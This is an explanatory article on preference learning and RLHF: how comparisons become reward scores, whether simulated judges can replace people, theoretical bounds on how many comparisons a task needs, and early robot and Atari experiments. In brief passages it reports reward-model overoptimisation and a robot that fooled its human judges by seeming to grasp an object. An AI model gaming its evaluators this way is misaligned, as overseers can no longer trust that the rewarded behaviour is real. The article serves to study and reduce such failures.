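# How many human comparisons preference learning needs, and whether simulated judges can stand in for people

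## How a system learns from comparisons, and who makes them

In preference learning, an AI system is trained on the choices of a judge who looks at two outputs, such as two answers to a question or two short films of a robot moving, and picks the better one. Each choice is called a comparison, or label. A training program uses many comparisons to estimate what the judge values, then changes the system to produce more of it. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention with the release of ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which the system acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards.

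The method exists because many goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down. A programmer who wants a simulated robot to do a backflip, for example, needs a formula that rewards only backflips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers spent two hours on such a formula and got a clumsier backflip than the one a person taught with about 900 comparisons in under an hour.

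### The training loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) described a training loop that later work has largely kept. The policy is the system being trained, seen as a rule for choosing actions or producing text. As it acts, a program cuts two clips of one or two seconds from its behaviour. A judge watches both and prefers one, calls them equal, or says they can't be compared, in which case the program discards the pair. The program then fits a second neural network, the reward model, to all the comparisons collected so far. The reward model scores any behaviour, and the policy is trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to earn high scores. These processes run at the same time, so new behaviour supplies new pairs to judge, and new judgments change the scores the policy is trained to increase.

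The reward model makes the method practical. A policy may need thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to grade. Christiano and colleagues needed human judgements on less than 1% of their agents' interactions, because the reward model scored the rest.

Language models go through the same loop after one extra stage. In the standard sequence, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), developers first train a model to imitate good answers written by people, which gives a sensible starting policy. That policy generates two answers to the same prompt, and a judge picks one. The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number.

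### From comparisons to scores

A comparison records which output won and nothing about the margin. Turning a pile of wins into scores takes an assumption about how judges choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It gives every output a hidden score $r$ and makes the chance of preferring A to B depend only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

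Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ is about 2.72, and 7.39 divided by their sum is 0.73, so the judge prefers A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 5 gives more than 99%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores, as Nathan Lambert shows in his online textbook, the RLHF Book. A clip's score is the sum of the scores at each moment in it.

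To fit the reward model, the training program adjusts it until the judge's actual choices come out as probable as possible. In practice it minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the judge's choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

In the example, a judge who picks A adds 0.31 to the loss and a judge who picks B adds 1.31. Each choice of A pushes the two scores slightly apart, and each choice of B pulls them together more strongly. If 73 judges in 100 pick A, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is about 1, so the either-or answers together measure how much better one output is than the other.

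The formula simplifies real judges in at least two ways. People make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time. That lowers the 73% to 71% and caps the reward model's confidence in any prediction at 95%. People also differ in reliability, and Liu and colleagues describe a common fix that multiplies the score difference by a reliability number for each judge. The judge in the example prefers A 88% of the time at a reliability of 2 and 50% of the time at a reliability of zero.

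### Training on the score

The reward model's score estimates what the judge wants, based on a limited set of outputs. A policy trained hard against this score tends to move towards outputs that were rare or absent in that set, where the reward model may be badly wrong. This leads to overoptimisation, in which further training raises the score while true quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In language models, the symptoms include repetitive or long-winded answers that score well but that people dislike.

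The usual safeguard is a charge for moving away from the starting point. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far a trained policy has moved from the policy it started from. To compute it, one samples outputs from the trained policy, takes for each the logarithm of how much more probable it has become, and averages. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. Training then maximises

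$$\text{average score} - \tau \times \text{KL divergence}$$

where $\tau$ sets the size of the charge. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model: it leaves the policy unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Overoptimisation can occur here too. Picking the best of 1,000 answers amounts to a KL divergence of about 6.

Some methods, most prominently direct preference optimisation, still need comparisons but not a separate reward model. For the objective above, the best possible policy gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\tau}$, up to a constant factor that depends on the prompt. An answer's reward therefore equals $\tau$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under that policy to its starting probability, plus a constant. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same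 prompt, so the constant cancels and a program can fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

The sample complexity of a task is the number of comparisons needed to reach a stated quality of result. This number can differ widely on the same task depending on whether the stated quality is "clearly better than at the start" or "as good as training on the true reward".

The timing of comparisons matters as well as their number. They can all be collected offline, before training begins, or online, while the policy is changing. Offline collection is simpler to organise, but the judge sees only early behaviour, and Christiano and colleagues found that it worked much less well in their game and robot experiments. Companies that buy labels often work in between. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes a typical contract as weekly batches over about six weeks, with the buyer hoping to see the model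 improve by the fourth or fifth. Practitioners generally want judges to compare outputs from the model in training or a closely related one, since different models write in different ways.

### The kinds of judge

Researchers designed the method for human judges. In the 2017 experiments, contractors took three to five seconds to compare two clips, each one or two seconds long. People can also misjudge what they see. OpenAI reports that one robot held its hand between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers added visual cues that let the judges see depth, as more comparisons from the same viewpoint would hardly have helped.

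A simulated judge is any program that answers comparisons in place of a person. The simplest is a scripted judge, which computes its answers from a known reward. In a video game, it adds up the points earned in each clip and picks the clip with more, or records a tie if both earned nothing. It avoids the errors people make when they are tired or misread a clip. But it works only where a reward already exists, and preference learning isn't needed there, so it is useful for testing methods. The nearest equivalent in language is a task with checkable answers. Lambert describes making comparisons automatically by pairing a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one.

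Most questions that people ask a language model have no such key. Gao and colleagues therefore used a gold reward model, a large reward model that an experiment treats as the true human preference. Theirs had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's earlier work on InstructGPT, a model trained on human comparisons. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, just as ordinary reward models are trained on people's choices, and then optimised policies against the proxies. Because the gold model always chose the answer it scored higher, its labels did not show how close the two scores were, and the researchers had to rescale the proxies' scores afterwards. "True quality" in such an experiment means the gold model's score, and the gold model is itself an imperfect copy of human judgement.

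A prompted judge is a language model instructed in words to say which of two outputs is better, and it needs no fitting. In *AlpacaFarm*, a simulation framework for testing training methods, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and other models written guidelines and worked examples and had them compare pairs of answers to everyday instructions. Such a judge can handle almost any task that fits in a prompt, but nobody can know its preferences in advance, and they may shift with the prompt's wording.

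In a conversation, the policy's later answers depend on what the person says next, so a simulation must also produce the person's messages. A simulated user is a language model that plays the person and may also judge the result. Its designer has to make it match both what people would write and what they would prefer. Giving one model both roles may carry a risk that exists with human raters. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the answers, since that person may reward flattery.

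In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a related technique, a program such as a test suite marks each answer right or wrong, so training needs no comparisons. Liu and colleagues regard it as a complement to preference learning, because such a program cannot check tone, helpfulness or style.

### Why researchers simulate

The obvious reason to replace people with simulated judges is cost. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, estimates that a human preference costs 1 to 10 dollars or more, and an AI preference less than a cent. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers about 300 dollars per 1,000 comparisons on short, simple instructions. Their prompted judges cost 12 dollars per 1,000 for evaluation and 6 dollars for training. By these figures, people cost 25 to 1,000 times as much as simulated judges, depending on who the people are and which model replaces them.

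Human labeling is also slow to arrange. Buyers of labels in mathematics or coding have to book weeks ahead, according to Lambert, and even a smaller contract can cost around 500,000 dollars. A program can label comparisons immediately, and this advantage is greatest in experiments on sample complexity, which repeat the same training run with different numbers of comparisons.

Experiments with human judges are hard to repeat for other reasons too. In the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues averaged their scripted-judge results over three or five runs, while each result with human judges came from a single run. One robot's progress was irregular because a contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule. With only one run, it is hard to tell whether a result reflects the method or a chance event like this.

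The last reason is that an experimenter who uses a scripted judge or a gold reward model knows the reward behind the answers and can score the finished policy on it directly. With people, the experimenter can only collect more comparisons. Gao and colleagues say they replaced people because the effects they wanted to measure were small, and fitting a curve to them took many measurements, each of which would have required many human labels.

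### Two uses that are easy to confuse

A researcher may use a simulated judge to find out cheaply how an experiment with people would turn out. A developer may instead use AI feedback as the training signal for a product. The software can look identical, but the two uses have different standards of success.

Dubois and colleagues built their framework for research into which training methods work, so that others could then apply those methods with human labels. They say they did not set out to train a good model on simulated labels. For their purpose, the simulated judge has to resemble people, including in their inconsistency, so they flipped a quarter of its answers during training.

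Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 for its Claude models, uses a model as the judge. Developers write a list of principles, for instance that an answer should be truthful or should not encourage violence. The model receives a prompt, two answers and some of the principles, and picks the answer that fits the principles better. Training then proceeds as it would with human comparisons. The developers have no reason to add human-like mistakes, and they may want the judge to disagree with the average rater when the principles call for it. They consider resemblance to people alongside consistency, safety and price.

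An experiment in *AlpacaFarm* shows the two standards pulling apart. The measure was how often human judges preferred a policy's answers to those of a fixed reference model:

| Source of the training comparisons | Human judges preferred the policy |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 44% |
| People | 55% |
| Varied, noisy judges built to resemble people | 43% |
| One consistent GPT-4 judge | 50% |

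Comparable figures in the same study carry a margin of about 1.7 points, so the noisy judges brought no measurable gain, while the consistent judge brought a real one. The ranking reversed when the judges were used for research. Policies trained with people or with the noisy judges eventually showed overoptimisation, but policies that the consistent judge both trained and evaluated did not. A researcher relying on that judge would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer than it can. The experiment covers one small model and simple instructions, but it shows that a judge's success in one use is poor evidence for its success in the other. For example, a company that trains a good product on AI feedback has not shown that its judge would predict the outcome of an experiment with people.

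According to Lambert, AI feedback has since become the default in training, although leading laboratories still treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage. The mix of human and AI feedback used to train the latest models is not public. Lambert also cites a rule of thumb from early debates about the two sources, which is that human comparisons are noisier but less biased than AI comparisons.

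Anyone who plans such an experiment, or has to decide whether to believe one, therefore needs to know how many comparisons the task requires and who should make them. The answers depend on each other. Random errors tend to cancel as comparisons accumulate, so a noisy judge mainly raises the number required. More comparisons from a biased judge only train the policy to reproduce the bias more exactly, because the bias does not cancel.

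## Estimating from theory how many comparisons a task needs

A more complex task usually needs more comparisons, but "complex" can refer to several quantities that affect the number differently. For a robot that lays a table, the reward is more complex if the judge cares about more things, such as speed, breakages and straight forks. The horizon is how long the robot works before the judge compares two attempts. The reward range is the gap between the best and worst possible scores, and label noise is the share of the judge's answers that are wrong. The experimenter largely controls two more quantities, which are how far the finished policy may fall short of the best one and how well the compared outputs cover good behaviour. If the judge sees only attempts that break plates, the robot learns little about how to place forks.

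### How much one comparison reveals

A comparison with two possible answers gives at most one bit of information. Ten comparisons have $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible sequences of answers, so they cannot single out one reward from more than 1,024 candidates. Suppose a reward has ten unknown weights, each to be placed on a scale of 16 levels. There are $16^{10} = 2^{40}$ such rewards, so no method can be sure of finding the right one with fewer than 40 comparisons. An experiment would reach this minimum only if every question split the remaining candidates in half and the judge never made a mistake.

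Real judges answer with some randomness, so an experimenter has to average over many answers. If a judge prefers A with probability $p$, the number of comparisons needed to show with 95% confidence that the preference is real is about

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{(p-0.5)^2} \approx \frac{0.96}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

Detecting a 55% preference takes about 385 comparisons, and detecting a 75% preference takes about 16. These numbers are optimistic because they assume that the observed share of wins equals the true share. The observed share falls below the true one about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the preference, an experimenter needs about 780 comparisons at 55% and 29 at 75%.

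Wrong labels make the preference look weaker than it is. If a random share $f$ of the labels is wrong, the distance between $p$ and 0.5 shrinks by a factor of $1-2f$, and the number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of $1/(1-2f)^2$. Flipping 10% of labels multiplies the count by about 1.6, 25% by 4, and 40% by 25. Dubois and colleagues flipped a quarter of their simulated judges' answers during training, so by this arithmetic they needed about four times as many labels to detect a given preference as they would have without the flips.

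Comparisons also give little information when the judge's answer is nearly certain. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the judge prefers one output with probability $p$, the information that one comparison gives about the score gap is $p(1-p)$, which is also the slope of the logistic curve at that gap. It is 0.25 when the two outputs are evenly matched and 0.0099, about 25 times less, when the judge prefers one of them 99% of the time.

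For example, suppose two good answers score 5 and 6 and a poor answer scores 0. A judge who compares the good answers directly prefers the better one 73% of the time, and about 18 comparisons can show that it is better. If the judge sees each good answer only next to the poor one, the good answers win 99.3% and 99.8% of the time. Telling those two rates apart takes about 3,900 comparisons. Each further point between the poor answer and the good ones multiplies this number by about 2.7 (e). This is the main reason theoretical counts can grow exponentially with the reward range.

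*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that a larger score gap makes a pair easier to put in the right order, even when the fitted scores are fairly inaccurate. Pairs with a large gap are useful for learning that good answers beat poor ones, but much less useful for learning which good answer is best.

### Fitting a reward and choosing a policy

Much of the theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and that only the weights are unknown. In a language model, the features can be the numbers that the network passes to its final layer. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed this case for offline comparisons and a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model. They fitted the weights with the usual cross-entropy loss. With probability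 at least $1-\delta$, the error in the weights is then at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $\gamma$ is a lower limit on the slope of the logistic curve, which depends on how large the scores can be. (This version leaves out a small correction for cases where the comparisons do not determine all the weights.) The bound counts an error only in so far as the compared outputs differed in the relevant features. If no pair differed in politeness, for example, the weight on politeness could be completely wrong without affecting it.

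A policy trained on the fitted reward may then fail because of an error the bound leaves out. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with only four possible outputs to show this. The greedy policy, which picks the output with the highest fitted score, falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are.

For example, suppose output A has been compared with a standard answer 1,000 times and won 731 times, which puts its score about 1 point above the standard answer's. Output B has been compared with the standard answer only twice and won both times. The best fit gives B the highest score that the assumptions allow, so the greedy policy chooses B. But an output only as good as the standard answer would win both comparisons a quarter of the time. Further comparisons do not help if nearly all of them involve A.

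The remedy is to be pessimistic. The program finds each policy's lowest score under any set of weights that fits the comparisons reasonably well, then chooses the policy whose lowest score is highest. In the example, A's score is plausibly between 0.86 and 1.14, while B's could be below zero, so the pessimistic policy chooses A. On the four-output problem, Zhu and colleagues proved that the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

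They also proved a general bound. Let $\Lambda$ measure how poorly the comparisons cover the features of the best policy's outputs, so that a larger $\Lambda$ means worse coverage. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best score, the pessimistic method needs at most roughly

$$n \approx \text{constant} \times \frac{\Lambda^2 d}{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on $\Lambda^2 d/\varepsilon^2$ by more than a constant factor on the hardest problems of this kind. It leaves open whether the factor $1/\gamma^2$, which carries the exponential dependence on reward range, is necessary.

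The pessimistic method cannot be applied directly to a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty, which discourages moving away from the starting policy, has a similar effect in practice because it keeps the policy close to outputs that the comparisons cover. They see the greedy policy's failure as an explanation for the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

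The penalty can also reduce the number of comparisons needed. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) cites results in which the number of offline comparisons grows as $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$ when $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall in the full objective, score minus penalty. Near the best policy for that objective, a small error in the reward lowers the objective by only about the square of the error. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) cites a matching lower bound of $d/n$ on the shortfall for a fixed penalty. Reducing this shortfall tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many comparisons instead of a hundred. But the best policy under the penalty may still score well below the best policy without it.

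### Longer behaviour in an unfamiliar environment

A robot has to learn what the judge wants and what happens when it moves its arm, but only the first requires a judge. In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) designed an algorithm that separates the two. It first explores without labels to learn how the environment responds. It then selects pairs of policies whose behaviour differs in ways that earlier pairs did not cover, and records one attempt by each policy. People compare all the recorded pairs in a single batch, and the algorithm fits a reward to their answers and computes a policy from it.

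If the reward is linear in $d$ features, the number of human comparisons grows as

$$\frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

with the horizon and some size limits left out. Here $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible score gaps. The formula does not contain the number of situations the robot can meet. An earlier algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues asked for a label on every pair of attempts, so its human count had an extra term: the number of situations squared, times the number of actions, times $d$. With 1,000 situations, 10 actions and 10 features, that term is 100 million, against 100 for $d^2$. In the newer algorithm, only the robot's unlabelled practice has to grow with it.

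The horizon matters much more. In the full theorem, the number of human comparisons grows with the fifth power of the horizon, so behaviour twice as long needs 32 times as many. One reason is that the reward can have different weights at every step, so a longer task has more unknowns. The reward range often grows with the horizon too. If each step can earn at most one point, the largest possible total equals the number of steps, and $\kappa$ grows exponentially with that total.

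Zhan and colleagues show that comparing single actions reduces the problem. The exponent then depends on how much reward one action can lose if every later action is the best possible. Misplacing a fork loses little, because the robot can move it again. But judges have a harder job, since they must assess an action by the best that could follow it, not by what the robot did next. Short clips, such as those in the 2017 experiments, also keep the range small, provided the clip itself shows whether the behaviour is good.

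The fifth power may come largely from the method of proof. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies offline comparisons of complete attempts. In its analysis, the part of the error caused by a wrongly fitted reward grows only with the square root of horizon times a coverage number. Keeping that part constant would require the number of comparisons to grow roughly in proportion to the horizon, if other quantities such as the reward range stayed the same.

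*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) also separates the judge from the environment, for a much wider class of rewards. It places a program between the judge and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The program keeps a list of all rewards consistent with the judge's answers so far. When the algorithm needs a score for some behaviour and the rewards on the list roughly agree, the program supplies the score without a new comparison. Otherwise the judge compares the behaviour several times with a fixed reference behaviour, and the program converts its share of wins into a score.

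The agent needs no more practice than it would with a known reward. The number of comparisons depends on the reward's complexity, the precision the algorithm requires and the smallest slope of the preference curve. Wang and colleagues measure complexity with the eluder dimension, which is roughly the number of times a reward can still surprise a learner who has seen every earlier example. For a linear reward, it is about $d$. When people compare complete attempts, a specialised version of the method makes the number of comparisons grow linearly rather than cubically with the eluder dimension, but that number then depends on the environment again.

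Wang and colleagues also prove that even unlimited comparisons may not be enough to identify the best policy if the learner does not know the curve that turns score gaps into probabilities, or if the judge always picks the higher-scoring option. Suppose a robot must choose between a sure medium result and a gamble that gives either the best or the worst result. A perfectly consistent judge reveals the order of the three results but not whether the medium one is close to the best or close to the worst, and the right choice depends on that. Scripted judges without added errors always pick the higher-scoring option, so these guarantees do not cover them.

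### Removing the exponential dependence on reward range

The exponential factor appears when a proof converts errors in predicted preferences into errors in scores by dividing by the slope of the logistic curve. When one answer nearly always wins, the slope is close to zero, so a tiny error in the probability can correspond to a large error in the score. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, argue that this is a real weakness of existing online methods, caused by their choice of which answers to compare. Many methods compare the current policy's answers with those of the starting policy. Once the current policy is clearly better, it wins almost every time, so the comparisons provide little information about how to improve it further.

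Their algorithm, SE-POPO, replaces the opponent at intervals. It first trains against the starting policy until the new policy beats it clearly, then uses the new policy as the opponent in the next interval, and so on. Each interval has to gain only a fixed amount, so the number of intervals is about equal to the reward range $R$. Within an interval, the algorithm also favours answers that might turn out to win more often than they have so far. The number of comparisons needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best score is then, apart from logarithmic factors,

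$$\frac{dR^7}{\varepsilon^2}$$

A seventh power still grows quickly. If all constants were equal, $R^7$ would fall below $e^R$ only when the range $R$ exceeded about 21, and below $e^{2R}$ only when it exceeded about 7. The main proof also assumes that the preference probabilities, rather than the reward, are linear in the features, although the researchers extend the result to more general cases.

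Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm on a language model with 8 billion parameters, using a reward model as judge. After three rounds, the model's answers to held-out prompts won 73.3% of comparisons, against 72.4% for direct preference optimisation repeated in rounds without deliberate exploration and 73.0% for an earlier exploration method. In another experiment, they changed only which policy supplied the second answer in each comparison. When both answers came from the current policy, the win rate against the starting policy rose from 87.0% in the second round to 91.2% in the third. When the second answer came from the starting policy, the win rate rose from 86.8% to 89.4%. The differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are small. Chen and colleagues also did not vary the reward range, so their results cannot confirm how the number of comparisons needed grows with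 that range.

Drawing both answers from the current policy can also fail. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) examines three earlier exploration methods on problems with only three options. In one problem, a method that draws both answers from the current policy keeps comparing two poor options and may never try the good one. With at least 16% probability, it remains far from the best policy for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the reward range divided by the strength of the KL penalty.

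In another problem, there are two good options, one better than the other by 2 points, but the starting policy nearly always produces a poor third option. Comparisons with the starting policy then fail to separate the two good options, again for exponentially long if the starting policy produces them rarely enough. The proof guarantees a shortfall of only 0.01, with a probability of only 1 in 64. It shows that the failure can happen, but gives little indication of how often it happens in practice.

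Li and Yan's own method compares answers from the two most recent policies. Its guarantee contains no exponential factor, but the number of comparisons needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^{2+\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. They suspect that some slowdown of this kind is unavoidable. So far, their proof covers only a finite list of options without prompts. SE-POPO avoids the slowdown in its guarantee by making the penalty very small as the number of comparisons grows.

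Poor coverage can also introduce exponential factors, because the starting policy may almost never produce the best answer. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that any learner therefore needs exponentially many samples in the worst case. Choosing a better opponent does not help if the best answer has never been sampled.

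Kim and colleagues then asked how much it helps to collect comparisons in rounds. They let $C$ measure how poorly the sampling policy covers the target policy, and $\varepsilon$ the remaining error in the policy's weights. A learner that uses only samples from the starting policy needs at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case. For a learner that draws each new batch from its latest policy, they give a total of about $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, because each batch covers the target better than the one before. This second figure is best read as the number of comparisons needed to overcome poor coverage. Even with ideal coverage the answers remain random, and the number of comparisons needed to average out that randomness still grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Collecting in rounds helps because the factor $C$ no longer multiplies that entire number.

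*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) proves that a learner needs no exploration bonus when its objective includes a KL penalty. The total shortfall over $T$ rounds then grows only with powers of $\log T$, and the bound does not depend on the eluder dimension. But the bound still includes a factor of $e^{2\eta}$, where $\eta$ is 1 divided by the penalty coefficient. Li and Yan report that the best coefficient for InstructGPT was about 0.01 to 0.02. At 0.02 the factor is $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, so the bound is too large to give a usable estimate of how many comparisons such a system needs.

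### A worked estimate

Take a reward with ten features, a tolerated error of 0.1 and a coverage number of 2, and suppose that no score can exceed 1 or fall below −1. The bound of Zhu and colleagues then contains

$$\frac{\Lambda^2 d}{\varepsilon^2} = \frac{4 \times 10}{0.01} = 4{,}000$$

The smallest slope $\gamma$ is about 0.197, and dividing by its square gives about 103,000 comparisons if the unknown constant is 1. The one-bit argument gave a minimum of 40 comparisons for ten weights with 16 levels each. OpenAI's backflip took about 900 comparisons, with a neural network as the reward model and no guarantee. The tasks and standards of success differ, but the theoretical estimates span a very wide range even for a small problem.

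The bounds are more informative about what happens when the task changes:

| Change | One judged output (Zhu and colleagues) | Longer behaviour (Zhan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many features | ×2 | ×4 |
| Half the tolerated error | ×4 | ×4 |
| Coverage number doubles | ×4 | The algorithm chooses its own pairs |
| Chance flips a quarter of the labels | ×4 | ×4 |
| Largest score rises from 1 to 2 | ×3.5 | ×3.5 |
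| Largest score rises from 5 to 6 | ×7.3 | ×7.3 |
| Horizon doubles, same largest score | Not applicable | ×32 |

The estimate for one judged output is 103,000 comparisons. It rises to just over a million with ten times as many features, or to about 414,000 if the tolerated error is halved. If several things change, the factors multiply. For longer behaviour, if the number of steps grows from 5 to 10 and each step can add one point, the largest score also rises from 5 to 10. The estimate then grows almost 700,000-fold, mostly because of the wider reward range, which alone contributes a factor of about 21,000.

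### Which parts of the theory a practitioner can use

The numbers are so large partly because the bounds must hold for the worst-case reward and pairs. The factor $1/\gamma^2$ treats every comparison as if it were the most lopsided one possible. If most pairs in an experiment are close, the average slope is far higher and the experiment needs far fewer labels.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replace part of the worst case with a measure of how well the actual comparisons cover different directions in the feature space. This can tighten their bound, but the bound still contains a slope that may shrink exponentially with the size of the reward. They found the theoretical formula for uncertainty cumbersome, so in their experiments they instead set the scale of the uncertainty from the median of past comparisons.

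Most of the bounds also assume that the true reward belongs to the family the learner is fitting. If judges care about humour and no feature captures it, more comparisons will reduce the random error but not the error from leaving humour out. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* goes beyond linear rewards and finds that the estimation error depends on the complexity of the family divided by the connectivity of the comparisons. Connectivity describes how well chains of comparisons link the outputs. If judges compare poems only with poems and proofs only with proofs, no number of labels will put the two groups on a common scale, so a few comparisons between the groups would help more than thousands within them.

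The Bradley–Terry assumption is harder to repair because people depart from it in several ways. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which no set of scores can reproduce. It also cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot reveal the mix of tastes in a group of judges. If half the judges always prefer short answers and half always prefer long ones, their pooled labels split evenly, as they would if everyone were indifferent. Identifying the groups requires rankings of three or more answers.

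*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) allows judges to deviate from the assumed model by a limited total amount during training. It proves upper and lower bounds on the loss that grow in the same way as that amount increases, so a better algorithm cannot remove all of the loss that the deviations cause.

The most useful results for planning concern which pairs to compare. Comparisons should include good behaviour, link different kinds of output and often set a policy against an opponent of similar strength. Shorter clips help by reducing the reward range, as long as judges can still tell what is good. Reducing label errors from 25% to 10% cuts the number of labels needed by about 60%. These recommendations follow from basic arithmetic as well as the formal theorems, so they will probably hold even if the assumptions are moderately wrong.

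The absolute numbers can't be used to set a labelling budget, but a pilot experiment can supply the missing constant, ideally with a simulated judge whose true reward is known. If 500 comparisons leave a shortfall of 0.2, the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rule predicts that about 2,000 will reduce it to 0.1. This prediction holds only while the judge, the reward range and the coverage stay the same. A second measurement at 1,000 comparisons would test whether the task follows the rule, which predicts a shortfall of about 0.14 at that point.

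## Label counts and human judges in games and robot control

Simulated robots and video games have a built-in reward, so they are well suited to measuring how many comparisons preference learning needs and to testing human judges against a scripted one. Two experiments, from 2017 and 2018, gave the first figures, and later studies of robot control still largely follow their design.

### The first counts

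Christiano and colleagues started with eight simulated robots, ranging from a cart that balances a pole to a four-legged walker called Ant. For each robot, they trained one policy on 700 human comparisons and others on 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons made by a script. With 700 comparisons, the policies did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. With 1,400, they did slightly better than those policies, perhaps because a learned reward also includes credit for behaviour that usually leads to success, which makes it easier to learn from.

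The seven Atari games were harder. The policy's only input was the screen, with the score blanked out, and the human judges gave 5,500 comparisons per game. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 scripted labels were enough to match or approach the performance of training on the true reward. Performance in Seaquest and Qbert also came close, but more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, the policy trained on scripted labels improved a great deal but never reached that level.

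The human labels took between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one game cost about 25 dollars. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would soon bring little benefit, but this depends on labels being very cheap. At the crowdworker price in *AlpacaFarm*, 300 dollars per 1,000 labels, 5,000 labels would cost 1,500 dollars.

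They also taught behaviours that had no built-in reward. Besides the backflip, which took 900 comparisons, they taught a two-legged runner to move forward on one leg with 800, and a car in the racing game Enduro to stay level with other cars with about 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and judged the results from videos. The counts therefore show what an expert judge can teach in about an hour, but there is no score to compare them with.

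### People against the script in 2017

On the robot tasks, 700 human comparisons did about as well as 350 to 700 scripted ones. In most of the games, 5,500 human labels did about as well as 5,500 scripted ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 scripted ones. Random error alone would produce a ratio close to 5,500 to 3,300 if people answered about 11% of comparisons wrongly. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the gap may also come from contractors applying different standards in the same run, and from their uneven working speeds, which concentrated many labels in the same narrow stretch of training.

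In three tasks, the human result differed sharply from the scripted one. People did better on Ant because their instructions told them to prefer a robot that stood upright, which helped the robot learn to walk. The true reward contained a similar bonus, but it worked less well. People also did better in Enduro because they gave credit for any progress towards overtaking another car. A policy that steers at random rarely overtakes, so it otherwise has little success to learn from. In Qbert, where a character hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks, the policy trained by people never got past the first level. Clips of under two seconds may be too confusing to judge in that game.

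These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look. Each human curve is a single run, and for two of the robots the judge was one of the researchers. The contractors also had little freedom to decide what was good. Those judging the hopping robot were told to look first at how far its centre moved to the right and to use its height to break ties. Those judging the games played for five minutes and then followed a short list of good and bad events. The researchers had also removed the penalty for using too much force from the robots' true rewards, because viewers can't see force. The experiment therefore mostly tested whether people can apply a given scoring rule to short clips. It provides less evidence about whether a script can predict what people would prefer without instructions.

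### More labels and more games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) repeated the game experiments. Their one major addition was to train the policy to imitate recordings of an expert player before any comparisons. Six of the nine games came from the earlier study. In the other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, a player acting at random almost never finds the reward.

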